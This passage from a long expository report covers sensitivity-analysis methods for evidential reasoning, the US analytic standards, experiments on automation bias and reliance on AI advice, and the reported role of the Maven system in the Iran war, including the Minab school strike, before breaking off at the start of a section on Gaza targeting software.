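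The builders also wanted to add sensitivity analysis, a semi-automatic way to summarise many alternatives as one event, and a way for users to set different maximum speeds for different areas. Different speeds would directly affect the doubts, because the fastest route would no longer always be the shortest.

Without sensitivity analysis, the user has to guess which input to change. Ten reports have ten weights and 45 doubts, so changing each once takes 55 reruns, and changing every pair takes another 1,485. Few people would do that through a menu during an incident. Bergsten and colleagues also expected that users would need some theoretical knowledge and practical experience before the method could make a real difference. For example, users would have to learn how a false report differs from one with no weight.

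### Explaining which inputs matter

In the method that Strat and Lowrance proposed, the program takes each item in turn and lowers the trust in it very slightly. It then repeats the calculation and divides the change in the hypothesis's support or plausibility by the size of this discount. The resulting slope is large and positive if the hypothesis depends heavily on the item, and negative if the item counts against it.

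Xu and Smets (1995) give a simpler method in *Generating Explanations for Evidential Reasoning*. They proved that, without the rescaling, the slope equals the difference between the results with and without the item. The table applies this to the path example, listing each item's effect on support and then on plausibility.

| Item | Both true | Only report 1 true |
|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | +0.24, 0 | +0.16, 0 |
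| Report 2 | +0.24, 0 | −0.24, −0.60 |
| Doubt about the journey | −0.24, −0.50 | +0.16, 0 |

Report 1 supports both paths, so it does little to separate them. Report 2 and the doubt have opposite effects, so the analyst knows to examine them. The contributions can add up to more than a path's total support, so a pie chart of them would make no sense. For example, "both true" has a support of only 0.24 before rescaling, but each report contributes 0.24 because the path has no support unless both reports are present.

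Dezzy did rescale, so the two methods give different results. The slope of "both true" with respect to the doubt is −0.22, which is the better guide to the effect of a small correction. Removing the doubt altogether changes the support by only 0.16, from 0.48 to 0.32, and this difference is the better guide when an analyst is considering dropping an item.

Xu and Smets also proposed a measure of how much information an item provides about the whole question, whichever answer it favours. In one example, a captain wants to know how many days late a ship will arrive, and has evidence about loading, the weather forecast and maintenance. Support for "no more than one day late" is 0.27 and falls to zero without the forecast, so the forecast matters most for that hypothesis. Across the entire range of delays, maintenance provides the most information, scoring 103 against 68 for the forecast and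 60 for loading. A program that labels an item "most important" should show whether the label applies to one hypothesis or to the whole question.

The information measure is based on the commonality of a set, which is the total mass on that set and every other set that contains it. The program takes the logarithm of each commonality, sums the logarithms and reverses the sign. The amounts of information from independent items about the same question add up. Five retellings of one rumour would therefore appear to provide five times as much information as one, so the measure does not help analysts find reports that share an origin.

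Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the US, recommend slopes mainly for inputs whose uncertainty is small. For larger uncertainties they describe "pinching", in which the analyst pretends to have settled one question and sees how much uncertainty remains in the result. In the path example, there are two ways to settle the question of the journey:

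- If the journey was easy, "both true" has [0.48, 1] and "only report 1 true" has [0, 0.40].
- If the journey was impossible, "both true" is ruled out and "only report 1 true" has [0.62, 0.77].

If instead a second interview makes witness 1 completely credible, the intervals are [0.43, 0.71] and [0.29, 0.57], in the same order as before. An analyst with time for only one enquiry would probably do better to have the sensor tested than to call witness 1. Pinching still requires the analyst to choose which outcome to assume, and assuming a retraction by witness 1, for example, would change the ranking.

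*Explainability in threat assessment with evidential networks and sensitivity spaces* (Kowalski, Zocholl and Jousselme, 2020) assesses whether any of four vessels threatened undersea communication cables. Its model combines evidence about a vessel's opportunity, capability and intent, and allows for sources that are only partly reliable. For one vessel, the paper shows in more detail how a plot of sensitivities lets the user compare the impact of different items of evidence.

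In *Explaining the impact of source behaviour in evidential reasoning*, Kowalski, Zocholl and Jousselme (2022) separate the impact of a report from the impact of the assumptions about its source, and express both measures in sentences. In the path example, suppose the 0.6 for report 2 comes from a sighting worth 0.8 and a witness with reliability 0.75. If the doubt is 0.5, "both true" leads only while the witness's reliability is above 0.625. A sentence stating that threshold would be more useful to a commander than a column of slopes, and would show that the ranking depends on an opinion about the witness.

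Kowalski (2021) explains in *Multi-source heterogeneous intelligence fusion* that a network of this kind is transparent by design but can still be hard to follow because of the number of variables and the way it combines information. The thesis therefore proposes tools to trace where belief, uncertainty and conflict come from.

| Method | What the user learns | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | How the result reacts to slightly less trust in an item | One rerun per item |
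| With and without | How much would change if the item were dropped | One rerun per item, or less |
| Information | How much an item narrows down the whole question | A sum over every set of possibilities |
| Pinching | What would change if one question were settled | One rerun per possible answer |
| Source behaviour | How far the result depends on trust in a source | Extra measures for each assumption about a source |

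"Or less" in the second row refers to a shortcut by Xu and Smets, which removes an item from a finished result by division instead of recomputing the result without it. The information measure takes little computation for a map cell with two possibilities but a lot for paths, because the 32 paths for five reports form more than four billion sets.

For a short list of reports, these reruns are practical today. Testing all 55 inputs for ten reports takes about 550 million steps, which a laptop can do quickly. A program could also search for the value at which the top two paths change places. By halving the range each time, it would find that value to within 0.01 in seven reruns for one input, or 385 reruns for all 55. The reruns take far longer for 36 reports. On the machine Bergsten and Schubert had in mind, testing how all 666 inputs affect the support for a single path would have taken four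 and a half days.

These methods vary only what is already in the model. In the underwater sounds example, they would correctly report that each recording contributes to the support for "submarine", but they would not show that animals might have made the sounds. They also treat five retellings of a rumour as five separate items unless somebody has recorded their shared origin. The rumour may then look like very robust evidence, because removing any one retelling hardly changes the support.

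### Official standards

The US standards for intelligence analysis address many of the same points. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued them in 2015 as Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. The directive replaced a 2007 version, and an amendment now requires the agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year. The standards apply to what analysts produce, whatever software they use.

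| Check | Closest requirement in the directive |
|---|---|
| Provenance and age | Describe the quality of sources, including possible deception and whether old information is still current |
| Weights | Explain the basis for uncertainty in the main judgements |
| Frame and runners-up | Identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses |
| Conflict | Acknowledge significant contrary information |
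| Quantity displayed | Use one fixed set of terms for likelihood |
| Inputs that decide the result | State the assumptions an argument hinges on, and what follows if they are wrong |

The directive also encourages analysts to explain which sources matter most to their key judgements. They can identify these with a sensitivity analysis. If a judgement differs from one in an earlier product, they have to say so. An analyst who reverses the order of two paths after assuming a slower submarine would therefore need a record of the earlier run. Charts and maps must meet the same standards as text, so a map that doesn't explain its colours would be hard to defend.

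The directive doesn't mention checking whether sources are independent of each other, which is the most important condition for Dempster's rule. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, helps indirectly by requiring sourcing information that lets readers retrieve the sources and judge their quality and scope. A careful reader could then discover that two reports come from the same sighting, if the original documents record this.

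The directive's terms for likelihood fit evidence intervals badly. Each term covers a range of probabilities, for example 20–45% for "unlikely", 45–55% for "roughly even chance", 55–80% for "likely" and 80–95% for "very likely". The interval for "both reports true" is [0.32, 0.66], which overlaps the first three ranges, although its pignistic probability of 0.47 would be a "roughly even chance".

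The choice of number can matter more than this. An analyst who mistook the support of 0.84 from two reports for a probability would write "very likely". Pearl's conversion, with a base rate of 5%, gives a probability of 0.25, which is "unlikely".

Analysts are not allowed to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence, because confidence concerns the basis for a judgement rather than how likely the event is. An evidence interval mixes the two. In the path example, an analyst might write that there is a roughly even chance the vessel went from the first position to the second. The analyst could add in a separate sentence that confidence in this is low, because slightly more doubt about the journey would move another path to the top of the ranking.

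The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Sustaining Decision Advantage* argues that these standards date from a time when information was scarce and long written reports were the main product. It warns that following them could become a bureaucratic performance. It reports that in 2023 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was taking in 70,000 new data points per second. Nobody can trace and reweigh that many items one by one, as an analyst could with the ten or so reports of a Swedish submarine incident. At that scale, it is more practical to check data in groups, such as everything from one sensor, supplier or classification program. Leaving out all of a sensor's data takes a single rerun, however many signals it has sent.

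## How far people rely on the output, and whether checking helps

An analyst who can inspect every weight and rerun every ranking may still accept the first path on the list without doing either. Most experiments on how people use a program's advice involve simpler tasks than submarine intelligence, such as judging the price of a used car. Researchers use these tasks because they need to know the right answer to tell whether a given kind of help improves decisions or only makes people more willing to follow the program.

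### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is the attitude of thinking well of a system and expecting it to be right. Reliance is acting on the system's output, such as by sending a ship to the place marked on the map. Warranted reliance means relying on the system when it is right, which in practice also requires noticing when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a similar definition, the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. It calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

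Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that it can erode a user's meaningful control over an AI system, so requiring a human to approve each decision is not enough protection. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can be just as dangerous. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

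Self-reports are a poor measure of how much people rely on a system. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) found that people who got more explainable recommendations said they had relied on them more, but their decisions showed no increase in reliance.

How often people agree with a system is a poor measure of how well they judge its answers. Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time, and an analyst accepts 75% of its answers. If the analyst rejects only the wrong answers, every decision is right, but if the analyst rejects answers at random, only 62.5% are right.

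A user's confidence in a display is not evidence that the display is accurate, because much of it comes from features that stay the same when the answer is wrong. The screen shows the same 0.83, in the same colour, for five retellings of a rumour as for five real witnesses. With generated text, the risk is the tone. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight.

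### Scoring evidence against rival explanations

Intelligence agencies tried to make analysts' judgement more systematic long before current AI systems existed. The best-known method is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), developed by Richards Heuer of the CIA. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and scores each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Only the negative scores count towards the total, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

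Suppose five pieces of evidence score 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for hypothesis A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for hypothesis B. ACH counts only the negative scores, so it ranks B first, with −1 against −2, even though four of the five items strongly favour A and almost nothing favours B. Dezzy's plausibility ranking has a similar weakness, because strong reports on a path do not raise its plausibility relative to other paths. ACH also has no step for base rates, and an analyst working through the evidence row by row can easily overlook that two rows may come from the same source.

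In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined a trial that randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to use ACH or to work as they liked. The analysts read about a prisoner from a region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, such as being employed or speaking a certain language, and which of these the prisoner had. They then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The researchers compared these estimates with a Bayesian calculation that treated the characteristics as independent within each tribe.

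| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Average error in a probability (random answers: 0.33) | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Rank correlation with the calculated order of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and calculated usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The ACH group was much better at recognising which characteristics were informative, but this did not make its probabilities more accurate. Dhami and colleagues found that this group was also less likely to use the sizes of the tribes. With only 25 analysts in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

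Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 1 helped more than the method did, reducing the average error across both groups from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, though averaging reduces the error of random answers by a similar amount.

Official handbooks nevertheless recommend ACH. The US government's guide for analysts calls it highly effective when there is a lot of data, but cites no evidence for this. Dhami et al. (2019) say the intelligence community still believes that the method encourages critical thinking and counters bias, and attribute this view to Marrin among others. The usefulness ratings give this view some support.

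The ACH group was also no better at ranking the tribes, which weakens the defense that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses rather than produce probabilities. A fairer objection is that real reports do not come with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, acknowledge that earlier tests of ACH used numerical evidence that was assumed to be perfectly accurate.

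Other experiments tested whether ACH reduces bias. In Whitesmith's 2019 study, which used an intelligence scenario, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. In an earlier study by Lehner and others, ACH reduced confirmation bias in people who were not analysts but had no effect on analysts.

The remaining argument for completing a table is that it lets a colleague see which evidence the analyst considered and how. These trials did not test whether colleagues find mistakes that way.

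### Wrong advice about aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias in a security setting by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and compare features such as its tail shape with a guide. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

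People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the program. The chance peaked at 25% for people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. These percentages include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance rather than mistakes.

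Participants also changed their answers slightly more often, by about 1.7 percentage points, when the program was described as extensively tested. In real life, extensive testing would be a sensible reason to rely on a program, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates were about 8% and 18% in trials where the advice was wrong.

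The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers. The groups still differed after adjustment for practice scores. But neither trust in AI nor knowledge and experience of it predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI.

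The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with an answer that was already right, and keeping such an answer is not aversion. The paper describes these trials as ones in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but it counts 516 of them. That is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which would be about 519 for 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, 44% of them with advice.

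Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, a study that also found aversion in the military. In it, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. They were strongly averse to the program's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. Less aversion is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound, so a study of this kind has to report separately what people do when the program is wrong.

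### Whether explanations reduce errors

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, made this separation in an experiment on used cars. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to each judge whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable. An AI system gave advice based on both the photographs and the technical details. Some participants saw only this combined advice. Others also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and the details, an explanation, or both. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time.

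| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Combined advice and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Combined advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Both kinds of help | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Participants with both kinds of help made the most correct decisions but were the least likely to overrule wrong advice. They followed the system more often in general, which raised their scores because it was usually right. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, more than any of the groups. If the system had been right less than about 47% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the extra help would have lowered their scores.

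Across the experiment, explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points but had no clear effect on how often people overruled wrong advice. Separate assessments raised the share of correct decisions by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant, and made people less likely to overrule wrong advice.

Participants followed the combined advice more often when they could see that the separate assessments of the photographs and the details agreed, but seeing a disagreement hardly changed their decisions. The system was designed to be equally accurate in both cases, so agreement was no reason to rely on it more. Outside the laboratory, agreement between independent sources is usually a reason for more confidence.

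This suggests that showing a conflict figure may not make analysts careful, because someone who sees "conflict 24%" beside a ranking may well ignore it. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate assessments only when they disagree, and stating what the disagreement means for the system's reliability. They have not yet tested this proposal.

People also judge explanations largely by the wrong features. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. Of the six features of an explanation that best predicted whether the AI was right, only grounding in evidence was also among the six that best predicted whether people trusted it. Agreement swayed people here too. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice overall, but 64.5% when one of the AI systems had confirmed their wrong answer.

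Some kinds of help do seem to improve judgement:

- **Sources.** *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased reliance on language models, while sources helped people reject wrong answers. But both could also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.
- **Time to think.** The same paper cites experiments in which measures that made people deliberate reduced over-reliance, although users liked them less.
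- **A choice of detail.** Hood found that experienced professionals were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to get, whichever level they chose.

Sources are the most relevant of these for an analyst with uncertain reports, because tracing them can show that a ranking is wrong. For example, the analyst may find that two of the reports supporting the top-ranked path came from the same fisherman. Reading an explanation of why that path ranks first may only make it more convincing.

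Software can also help analysts without recommending a conclusion. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 students of intelligence and security 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful. The students had 30 minutes to answer questions about the attack and judge how likely certain claims were. The control group had an ordinary keyword search. The other group had an AI search that answered questions and cited its sources, automatic summaries, and highlighted names, places and times.

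The group with AI gave better answers than the control group, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experts. It was no more confident in its sources than the control group. The experiment tested how well people find and summarise information under time pressure. The researchers see limits to using AI on ambiguous and contradictory material.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent judgements by a person and an AI system, instead of showing the person the system's advice. In submarine analysis, the analyst would write down their own ranking of the paths before opening the program's list. If the analyst looks at the list first, their agreement with it is not independent support for the top path.

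### What six analysts thought of a new tool

Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Intelligence Analysis*, asked professional analysts about CISpaces, a research prototype available to teams of analysts. Users draw a diagram that connects pieces of information to the conclusions they support or contradict. The program then finds sets of claims that can all be held without contradiction and presents each set as a possible hypothesis. It also records provenance and can collect information from the public.

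Six analysts from Britain and the United States took part, none of whom had been in the focus group that helped shape CISpaces. They watched a ten-minute video of the tool in use, but did not use it themselves, and then answered 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions in writing.

Most of their answers were favourable. They liked being able to compare hypotheses side by side and to see how a colleague had reached a conclusion. But they also had doubts:

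- **Time.** One analyst thought that drawing the diagrams would make the work take ten times as long, and wrote that "time is the one thing that analysts don't have".
- **Compatibility.** CISpaces might not work with the systems their organisations already used, and security restrictions could make it hard to share analyses.
- **Training.** All six considered a training module and a manual essential.
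- **Repeated information.** One analyst pointed out that different reports of a single piece of information can look like several separate pieces.

Several analysts thought the tool would suit long-term analysis better than urgent work, and some suggested using it for training. Time is also a concern with Dezzy, because an analyst who has to trace every report and test every assumption during a submarine hunt may not finish before the submarine leaves. The program should therefore run as many of these checks as possible automatically.

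Toniolo and colleagues conclude that their methods may improve analysts' performance, but they measured how useful six people expected CISpaces to be after watching a video. ACH is a reason for caution, because many professionals also consider it useful but the trials found no gain in accuracy. Their statistical model of what would make analysts adopt CISpaces even implied that analysts who expected better analyses from it found it less useful. Toniolo and colleagues attribute such odd results to the small sample and treat the model's findings as tentative.

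### Testing a system when the truth seldom comes out

In the car-price experiment, a panel of three experts decided which prices were reasonable, and in the aircraft experiment, the pictures had known answers. The Swedish analysts rarely had a comparable standard for judging answers. A tester would need about 100 incidents with known outcomes to have a good chance of showing clearly that a program puts the true path first 54% of the time rather than 40%. But even among the close-range Swedish reports, few counted as confirmed activity, and a confirmed sighting does not reveal the rest of the submarine's route.

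The incidents where the truth comes out are also unusual. When U 137 ran aground, everyone learned where it was, but a submarine that runs aground may have behaved differently from one that escapes. A program that does well on such cases could still do badly on those where the truth never comes out.

Simulation avoids this problem, and Bergsten and colleagues used it to test their program for predicting the next report. They divided the map into squares and time into intervals. A rule might be that if reports came from square I4 five intervals ago, F4 three intervals ago and E5 now, the next will come from E7 in two intervals. They searched for useful rules with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies rules and keeps the ones that score best.

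A rule can be as narrow as this example or cover many squares and intervals. Narrow predictions are more useful but less likely to be right, so the scoring rewarded a balance between usefulness and accuracy. The best simulated result was 54% correct, to within 5 kilometres and 48 minutes, and Bergsten and colleagues thought the rules would be very useful if real results came close to this.

The program would probably do worse in practice, because it learned from simulated reports and could have picked up regularities in the simulator that real submarine crews and witnesses do not follow. The 54% also needs a comparison with a simple rule, such as predicting that the next report will come from the same area as the last one. If that rule were right 50% of the time, the learned rules would add little.

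Analysts can score predictions of the next report against real data, because the next report eventually arrives whether or not anyone learns what caused it. But a correct prediction would not prove that the program had modelled the submarine correctly. If holidaymakers often report strange objects from the same bay on summer evenings, a program can learn to predict their reports even if no submarine is there.

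A navy could test the system under more realistic conditions by sending one of its own submarines through an archipelago without telling the analysts its route. Real witnesses and sensors would produce the reports, and the navy could compare the program's maps and rankings with the submarine's log. Although such exercises would be expensive and the crew might not behave like intruders, the exercises would test the parts of the system that must be invented in a simulation.

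Some mistakes can be detected without knowing the truth. In the ACH trial, one group's four probabilities added up to 1.77 instead of 1, so at least some of them had to be wrong, whichever tribe the prisoner came from. A program also makes a detectable mistake if its result rises when someone enters the same report twice. A system can pass such tests and still be inaccurate, because a consistent calculation can start from bad weights or an incomplete set of hypotheses.

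Bergsten and colleagues argued that analysts have to master the techniques and tools themselves rather than leave them to consultants, especially when the material is top secret. They argued that much of the power of data analysis comes from being able to try out an idea as soon as the analyst has it. They wrote that, without this kind of full-time access, they had explored the material only superficially in their own work.

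They based the claim on their experience as outside experts and did not test it. Hood's finding that professionals did better when they controlled the level of explanation is consistent with it. The West Point results fit less well, because general knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. But that survey did not measure anything as specific as knowing how a particular program treats a duplicate report or a broken sensor, and analysts need that kind of knowledge to notice when the first path on the list should not be there.

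## Military decision support in use today

Dezzy's users worked with a few reports at a time and could open every one. The Maven Smart System, the main software of this kind in the US military, draws on more than 150 data inputs. Officials have described what it shows users and how many people use it, but have said very little about how it weighs one piece of information against another.

### What Maven shows, and to whom

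The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone footage automatically. Google, its first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the software company Palantir later built a command-and-control platform. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the platform takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared and intercepted signals. Computer vision programs draw yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes a weapon for each target.

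The US military used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that Maven combined the sources into a "common operating picture" of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports from the same talk that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, reports that Stanley also showed heat maps at a Palantir event that month. The heat maps may resemble Dezzy's evidence maps, but the published accounts don't explain what their colours measure.

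Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Within the Marine Corps, only selected commands had access until October, through one secret network. Now all its commands, including the reserves, can use the system on any network open to their staff, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Coast Guard's plans also include the system (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). NATO acquired a version in March 2025 for the headquarters that run its operations.

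In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. That status brings stable long-term funding. Maven's uses are spreading beyond intelligence to logistics, troop readiness and budgeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that it had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

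Maven also contains large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, but accounts of their role differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Anthropic's model Claude as scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. All three could be true if Claude extracted facts from documents and another part of Maven turned them into suggested targets, but the published accounts don't show whether this happened.

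They may also be out of date. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over safety guardrails, and the Trump administration sought to replace Claude in its networks with rival models.

The military wants such models because it has so much text to process. Officials told Terrill's publication that Maven helps to process about 6 million pages a day. At two minutes a page, reading them would take 25,000 people eight hours. Nobody can check that many pages against their summaries, so analysts can only check samples. According to a Tom's Hardware text reposted on SoylentNews, the head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated".

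### What outsiders know about its methods

| Step | What officials and Palantir have described | What the published accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in data | Types of source and their number | How far Maven trusts each source |
| Recognising objects | Computer vision trained on millions of labelled images | Error rates by object, terrain and sensor |
| Combining | A single shared picture | The rule for combining, and how it treats items with a common origin |
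| Suggesting targets | Lists, priorities and matching weapons | The number that orders the list |
| Handling text | Language models that summarise documents | How anyone checks the summaries |

None of these accounts shows that Maven uses evidence theory. It may use ordinary probability, fixed rules, learned scores or a mixture. Users with a security clearance may know more than the public.

Accuracy figures are rare. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson wrote that analysts in one US Army corps recognised a tank correctly 84% of the time, but Maven's software did so only about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to Maven today.

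Learned models are harder to check than Dezzy. A Dezzy user who doubted a path could find the 0.6 behind it and ask who had chosen that number. An engineer can print the millions of numbers inside an image classifier, but none corresponds to a reason such as "the witness was far away". The analyst sees only a label and a score, such as "missile launcher, 0.9".

Someone has to test the classifier on images with known answers to find out whether its 0.9 scores are accurate. If they are, about nine in ten detections scored 0.9 will be correct. A classifier that passes this test on desert images can still fail it on images of snow, so the test images have to resemble the present scene.

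When the objects a program looks for are rare, most of what it flags can also be false alarms. Suppose a region has 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers, and a program finds 95% of the launchers while wrongly flagging 1% of the other vehicles. It flags 19 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so only 16% of the flagged vehicles are launchers. A commander who hears that the program finds 95% of launchers may easily assume that most of the flagged vehicles are launchers.

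A language model can add a fluent reason for each item, but that reason may not match the calculation behind the score. Readable numbers and records are therefore an advantage, provided somebody reads them. The mistake behind the worst known targeting error of the Iran war was an ordinary database entry, and a warning about it was on record.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, is the fullest account and draws on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

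The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016 a fence and a separate entrance divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2022 new walls also separated a medical clinic from the base, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The main US database still listed the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 one analyst had noticed the changes to the school site and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database.

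CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development software carried alerts that some target records were years old and needed re-verification. Commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which carried more of CNN's report, adds that a senior officer had to approve any target with such an alert before it could join the target list. Analysts had updated the records of mobile targets and the most dangerous sites first, so many fixed sites still had old records, some more than ten years old.

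Reports differ on the age of the evidence. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Either the images were older, or the people who looked at them missed these features.

Maven received the site with its old label and included it in its recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take staff hours, but Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. The officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that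 no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that checks the intelligence behind a target again for inconsistencies. According to a person familiar with the matter, it has already caught some.

In March, officials had told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. Both accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's. People made the error and left it in the database, the software passed it on, and some of its users relied on the software to catch it. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the published reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school.

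Using software to compare old and new images of every fixed target might have prevented the strike. Albergotti's military sources explained that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for such a comparison. But a reviewer who saw only the old record had no anomaly to notice, and so no reason to ask for one.

Old records become a serious risk when lists are long. Suppose 200 targets on a list have ten-year-old records, and 1% of such sites change their use each year. About 19 of the 200 will have changed, even though each individual record is probably still correct. (Both numbers are made up.)

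The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on that team reviewed the site. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

The Pentagon has kept its full report secret. In October its leaders planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Cohen found in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July commanders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. A US official told him that the internal investigation was meant to replace that review.

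### Target lists in Gaza

The accusations about Gaza concern how software rated people, as well as the data it received. For *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They described a program called Lavender that scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

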